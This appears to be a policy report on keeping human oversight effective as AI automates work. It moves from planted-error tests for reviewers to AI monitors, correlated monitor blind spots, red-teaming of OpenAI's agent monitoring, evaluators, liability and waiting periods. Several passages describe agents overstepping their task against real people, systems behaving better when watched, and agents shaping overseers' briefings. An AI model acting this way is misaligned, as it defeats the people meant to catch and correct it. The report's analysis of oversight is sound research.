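A regulator can easily check whether each letter has a signature, but can't tell from it whether the reviewer catches errors. A rule could instead require a firm to plant errors in its ordinary work and catch a minimum share of them, much as reactor operators have to pass an operating test each year.

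A regulator might plant 100 faulty letters among the insurer's over several months. If the insurer caught 75, its true detection rate would probably be between 66% and 83%. That is precise enough to distinguish careful handlers from hurried ones who catch 10%. The insurer could still decide how many handlers to employ and how long they read, but it would have to spend enough to pass the test.

The test should cover the whole process, including letters that no person sees. If the insurer had to stop at least half of the faulty letters, its two handlers could read only the doubtful letters, which stops 60% of the faulty ones, but could not meet the requirement by signing everything, which stops 10%. A rule requiring a person to sign every letter would forbid the first approach and allow the second.

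A detection target also needs a limit on false alarms. In the simulation in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, the detection rate just after the best checker failed was 21.5% when staff could wrongly reject 5% of good outputs and 50.6% when they could wrongly reject 20%, with no difference in skill. A health insurer's doctors could likewise catch more wrongful payments by refusing more valid claims.

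Planted errors work best where people agree on the right answer. A wrong hiring decision is harder to define, but a regulator could submit pairs of applications that differ only in gender or nationality and compare the results. Firms might learn to recognise planted cases, so testers would have to keep changing them.

A firm might pass such a test with an AI checker and no human reviewer, which would be acceptable if the law's only purpose were accuracy. If people should also be able to appeal to a human, the law could require staff with the time and authority to reconsider disputed decisions. If 5% of the insurer's customers appealed and each case took an hour, the appeals would take 300 hours a month. The insurer would need three handlers for this, instead of the 20 needed to read every letter carefully. It would still need tests or spot checks to find the errors that customers did not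 dispute.

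## What this means for human oversight of advanced AI

A rule that makes the insurer catch faulty letters protects customers from an AI system's mistakes. Plans for keeping advanced AI safe also rely on people to notice when a system does something nobody allowed it to do, and to stop it before the harm spreads. The evidence from translation, customer support and radiology is mostly about mistakes, so it applies better to catching mistakes than to stopping unauthorized actions.

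### Four jobs for people

Suppose an AI company has agents write the code that trains its next model. An engineer checks the quality of the code. A manager authorises actions, such as letting an agent use more computers. A security team looks for misconduct, which here means an agent overstepping its permissions or concealing what it did. Someone also has to be able to stop the agents, undo their work and correct the model.

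The commercial evidence applies almost unchanged to quality checks. If the agents' code has few faults and tests catch most of them, the company can stop paying engineers to read it, just as a portrait studio can drop its final check. But the company should keep checking work that other safeguards depend on, such as a test for dangerous abilities, long after it stops reading ordinary code. A fault in that test could make a dangerous model look safe, and people outside the company would bear most of the harm.

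The evidence on authorising actions partly applies to advanced AI. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so frequent small approvals probably offer little protection against more capable agents either. But besides accuracy, another reason to have a person authorise something is accountability. A board has to answer for releasing a model, so it would have a reason to make that decision itself even if software could predict its decisions 99 times out of 100.

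Noticing misconduct differs from checking quality in two ways. First, a system might behave better when it expects scrutiny, whereas a mistranslated sentence is the same whoever reads it. A good detection rate on planted cases is therefore weaker evidence here than in translation. Second, a single discovery is far more useful. A reviewer who catches 10% of mistranslations leaves the other 90% in print. But if a model misbehaves 20 times and reviewers have an independent 10% chance of noticing each time, they have an 88% chance of noticing at least once, and the company can then investigate every copy of the model. That helps only if the early attempts do limited damage, because reviewers have just a 10% chance of preventing a disaster on the first attempt.

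The commercial cases offer little evidence about stopping a system. Commonwealth Bank reversed its job cuts within weeks, but its voice bot was not attacking anyone. A closer example comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a test of hacking skills in which agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests of this kind, then tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them. It reported the incident in August and resumed most of its testing around the end of September.

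Such a pause would be harder for a company whose customers use the system every day, and harder still if its staff could no longer do the work themselves. That is a real risk if the company has let their skills decline because it has a good automatic checker, as in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*.

### Why saved labour is the wrong measure

Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions a year, and one action in 100 million causes $5 billion of harm. That is one disaster every ten years on average, or an expected loss of $50 per action. A $2 check that catches only 10% of the dangerous actions is worth having because it prevents $5 of expected harm. But if the company would pay only 5% of the damage, each check reduces its own expected loss by 25 cents, so it would save money by ending the checks.

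The company would be slow to correct that choice from experience, because even without any checks it would have a 61% chance of going five years without a disaster. During those years its accounts would show the wages saved but not the added risk. By contrast, a translation agency that stops checking may hear from annoyed clients within months.

A firm may be right to end quality review once it costs more than it saves, provided the firm counts everyone's losses. Oversight of dangerous actions guards against rare harms that fall largely on people outside the firm, so the firm can't judge whether to keep it by the labour it uses or by a year without incidents. Some checks are still not worth their cost. If reviewers sign without looking and catch only 1% of dangerous actions, the $2 check prevents 50 cents of harm on average, and the money would do more good elsewhere.

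### How laboratories oversee their own agents

Leading AI laboratories largely rely on exception handling to oversee their own agents. A separate AI model, called a monitor, reviews an agent's actions and the text in which it plans them. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that one frontier agent typically monitors another, alongside ordinary computer security. When a monitor finds something suspicious, it can trigger an automatic safeguard or refer the case to a person, according to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026). People also make larger decisions, such as when to start training a model or release it.

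The monitor therefore determines most of what people see. If the insurer's software fails to refer a faulty letter to a handler, the customer may still complain, but there may be no customer to notice when an agent misbehaves inside a laboratory's own computers.

Two findings from late 2026 suggest that this arrangement needs more testing than it has had. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported gaps in the monitoring OpenAI had in place on 21 July. One reviewer was from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, and the other was from Redwood Research. They had three weeks and access to OpenAI's code, and they interviewed about a dozen of its staff. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, October 2026). In December, the AI Security Institute reported that several properties that make it possible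 to monitor AI systems are weakening.

Neither finding means that monitoring has stopped working. But two outsiders found the gaps at OpenAI by spending three weeks looking for them. A company that instead waits for an incident to test its monitors may learn of such gaps too late.

### Whether competition removes people one decision at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing it. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of what people contribute, that need weakens. Competition drives the process. An insurer that keeps a person involved in every decision is slower and more expensive than a rival that does not, so it has to stop doing so or lose business. A government with faster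 rivals has a similar reason to hand decisions over to AI.

Each step can look sensible to whoever takes it. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that this erosion could end in an existential catastrophe, even without hostile AI or any single transformative advance. The commercial evidence fits part of their account. Anthropic removed most approvals for many of its users by changing one default. In the model of AI chains, a small improvement can make several human checks uneconomic at once.

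Making fewer decisions does not necessarily mean losing control. Shareholders own a company without approving its invoices. If AI systems reliably do what people want, people could get more of what they want while deciding less. But even an owner with perfectly obedient AI has to keep up with competitors. Shareholders' control also depends on being able to replace the managers, which becomes difficult if nobody else can do the work.

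Governments can also remove the competitive pressure on a decision by making the same rule for everyone, as they do when they require every airline's pilots to practise. This is a strong reply when one government can regulate all the competitors, but a weaker one when they are in different countries. Kulveit and colleagues also call for comprehensive regulation and international coordination, so the disagreement is mainly about whether governments will act in time.

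*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two scenarios of this kind, including Kulveit and colleagues'. It points out that both assume, sometimes without saying so, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence. But an accident, a recession or a change of government could interrupt the process and give people a chance to reverse it. That chance is worth more if the staff who did the work are still there. Commonwealth Bank could keep its 45 workers because they had not yet left. A bank that had run without such staff for ten years would have to recruit and train them first.

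Competition may also raise standards. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy each other's responsible practices. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and reports that those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing about it from a few people. This mechanism is plausible, though the evidence comes from the head of Anthropic and reflects well on the company. It should work best for practices that recruits can see and that companies would much rather adopt than lose recruits over. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, and that its example encourages rivals to join both races.

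Radiologists still read most scans, but partly for reasons that could change, such as rules, staff shortages and weaknesses in the AI. Commercial experience therefore does not settle whether human review will last.

### Five responses and how each could fail

The main proposals for keeping people in control put the costs on different parties, and their failures would come to light in different ways.

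| Response | Who pays | Main pressure on it | How its failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few consequential human decisions | The developer, in expert time and delay | To hurry, and to treat fewer decisions as consequential | Years without a refusal, or an incident that began with a step nobody had to approve |
| AI checking AI | The developer, in computing power | To use the cheapest checker and silence false alarms | An outside test or an incident reveals something that every checker passed |
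| Embedded evaluators | The developer or the evaluator now; perhaps a shared fund or a government later | To stay on good terms with the developer | More redactions, less access, or an incident in an area they could not examine |
| Liability | The developer and its insurers, after the harm | Limited funds and the difficulty of proving fault | Victims who go unpaid, or insurers who refuse cover |
| Waiting periods | The developer, in lost time, and customers, who get new products later | Rivals and investors who do not want to wait | Records of the new model doing research too early, or waits that end before anyone has tested it |

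### Fewer decisions, with more time for each

In the earlier example, 10 million two-minute checks cost $20 million a year and catch 10% of dangerous actions. The same money would buy 100 hours of expert work, at $200 an hour, on each of 1,000 decisions, which might include whether to give agents access to a new system or start training a larger model. If experts caught 80% of the dangerous actions that depend on those decisions, they would prevent more harm than the two-minute checks as long as more than one in eight dangerous actions depended on a decision they examined.

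Claude Code users reject plans more readily than permission prompts, which offers some support for this approach. The approach also resembles what Catalini and colleagues call a "sandwich", in which people set the aim, machines do the work, and people check the result and take responsibility for it. They recommend that companies organise themselves this way but consider it fragile, because the people who check the result become fewer and have to answer for more.

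The experts also need some information that does not come from the agents. If agents write the briefing, choose which test results to include and summarise the risks, the experts may spend their 100 hours examining the agents' account of the work without ever examining the work itself. Part of the budget should therefore go to tests that the experts choose.

### AI checkers that share blind spots

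Oversight would often be worse without AI's help with checking, since Anthropic's classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. But Catalini and colleagues warn that several AI checkers may make the same mistake.

Suppose a monitor misses 10% of misconduct. If a second, equally good monitor errs independently, the two together miss only 1%. But if half of what each one misses is invisible to both, and they miss the rest independently, together they miss 5.3%. A third monitor with the same blind spot would reduce this only to 5.0%.

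A person might not help much either. Anthropic's testers stopped 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. Someone who noticed the remaining cases at that rate would reduce the share missed to 4.4%. But the testers stopped only about 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier had allowed, and at that rate the person would do no better than the third monitor.

A laboratory could look for a checker with different weaknesses, perhaps a model from another developer. That would mean showing confidential research to a competitor's product, or paying to run a less capable model with public weights. Testers would also have to measure how often the checkers miss the same planted cases, because two checkers can each have a high detection rate and still share the same blind spots. All this would use computing power that the laboratory could otherwise spend on running more agents.

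### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower gains in AI capabilities and warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. It also committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

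In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal AI tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), these organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

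Such access allowed METR to conclude, in its first large report from inside Anthropic, that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement where other experts might have disagreed. Readers know this because METR had the right to disclose when its findings depended on redacted material.

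Paying evaluators is a further difficulty. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation, and Accenture is its largest user of Claude Code, as Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out. Anthropic acknowledges that money from a shared fund or a government would be better, but says it is paying directly because neither source exists yet.

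Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would bar many people with such ties from auditing a firm. Gyges wrote this in September, before METR's staff moved in, and the November report shows that they can publish a conclusion that increases concern about Anthropic. But the point about authority still stands, because these evaluators can notice and report misconduct, while Anthropic decides whether to stop or correct a system.

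Bank supervisors, whom Amodei gives as a precedent, have legal powers that METR does not. Creating an equivalent for AI would take more than a law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), a review of OpenAI's proposals for regulation, found that most of what such a system needs does not exist yet, including institutions to assess companies and methods to measure risk. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reports doubts about the science of evaluation and the field's independence. More access will not help evaluators much if they do not yet have reliable tests to run.

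### What liability can and cannot reach

Liability makes a company pay for harm to others, which gives it a reason to keep checks that save little labour. In the earlier example, a company that had to pay for all the damage would keep the $2 checks, because each one would save it $5. This works without anyone watching the company, as long as it expects a court to hold it responsible.

Liability works worst for the harms that worry people most. A company worth $10 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, so it has a reason to spend on prevention as if the damage were only $10 billion. Compulsory insurance could make more money available to victims, but insurers have limited funds too. Victims would also have to show what the system did and that the company was careless, which is difficult if the company holds most of the records.

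In the November essay, as Mowshowitz quotes it, Amodei argues that companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obey safety regulations. He also argues that liability alone cannot ensure safety, and Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Catalini and colleagues give liability a larger role. They expect firms to sell insurance against AI failures, which would give the insurers a reason to pay for checking. If they are right, premiums could serve as an early warning, since an insurer that raises its price or refuses cover reveals its judgement about risk before any harm occurs. But insurers would have little evidence for pricing a kind of disaster that has never happened.

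### Waiting before the next model

In his November essay, Amodei also proposes a legal waiting period to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. A developer with a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to make later models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

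Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own. According to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), the company can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time, and Amodei calls the step an experiment. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) interprets the difference between 14 and 60 days as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month.

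A waiting period delays progress by less than its full length, because the company keeps working with its older model. If the new model would make research s times as fast, then

delay = length of the wait × (1 − 1 ÷ s).

If the new model would double the speed of research, a 14-day wait delays progress by seven days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days delays it by 30 to 45. If it would make research only 10% faster, even a 90-day wait delays progress by about eight days. The rule therefore delays a company most when the new model would speed up research most, which is also when there is most reason for caution.

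In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait inadequate and objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer one without guarantees that competitors will do the same. If six more generations of models would take AI beyond Anthropic's control, and all progress stopped during each wait, six 14-day waits would gain 84 days and six of the longer waits would gain 12 to 18 months. If work continued at half speed with the older model, the gains would fall to about six weeks and six to nine months. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what its competitors do. Amodei considers stopping neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such AI first.

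How people use the delay may matter more than its total length. A waiting period gives evaluators time to examine a model before it starts to influence its successors, but two weeks is short. Rein and Kaufman spent three weeks examining OpenAI's monitoring alone, and the AI Security Institute needed at least four weeks after reporting its incident to make its first changes. If evaluators found a serious problem on the tenth day of Anthropic's wait, only the company could decide to extend it, whereas under the proposed law the agency could also extend the wait.

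In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether AI companies should regulate themselves at all. He observed in September that Anthropic was ahead in the race while preparing to sell shares. Such a company can gain from a rule that slows everyone equally, but lose heavily if it waits alone, so a long voluntary wait is unlikely to last, whatever the company's motives. A legally required wait would need inspectors who can see which model did which research, because outsiders could hardly tell a company that waited 90 days from one that only said it had.
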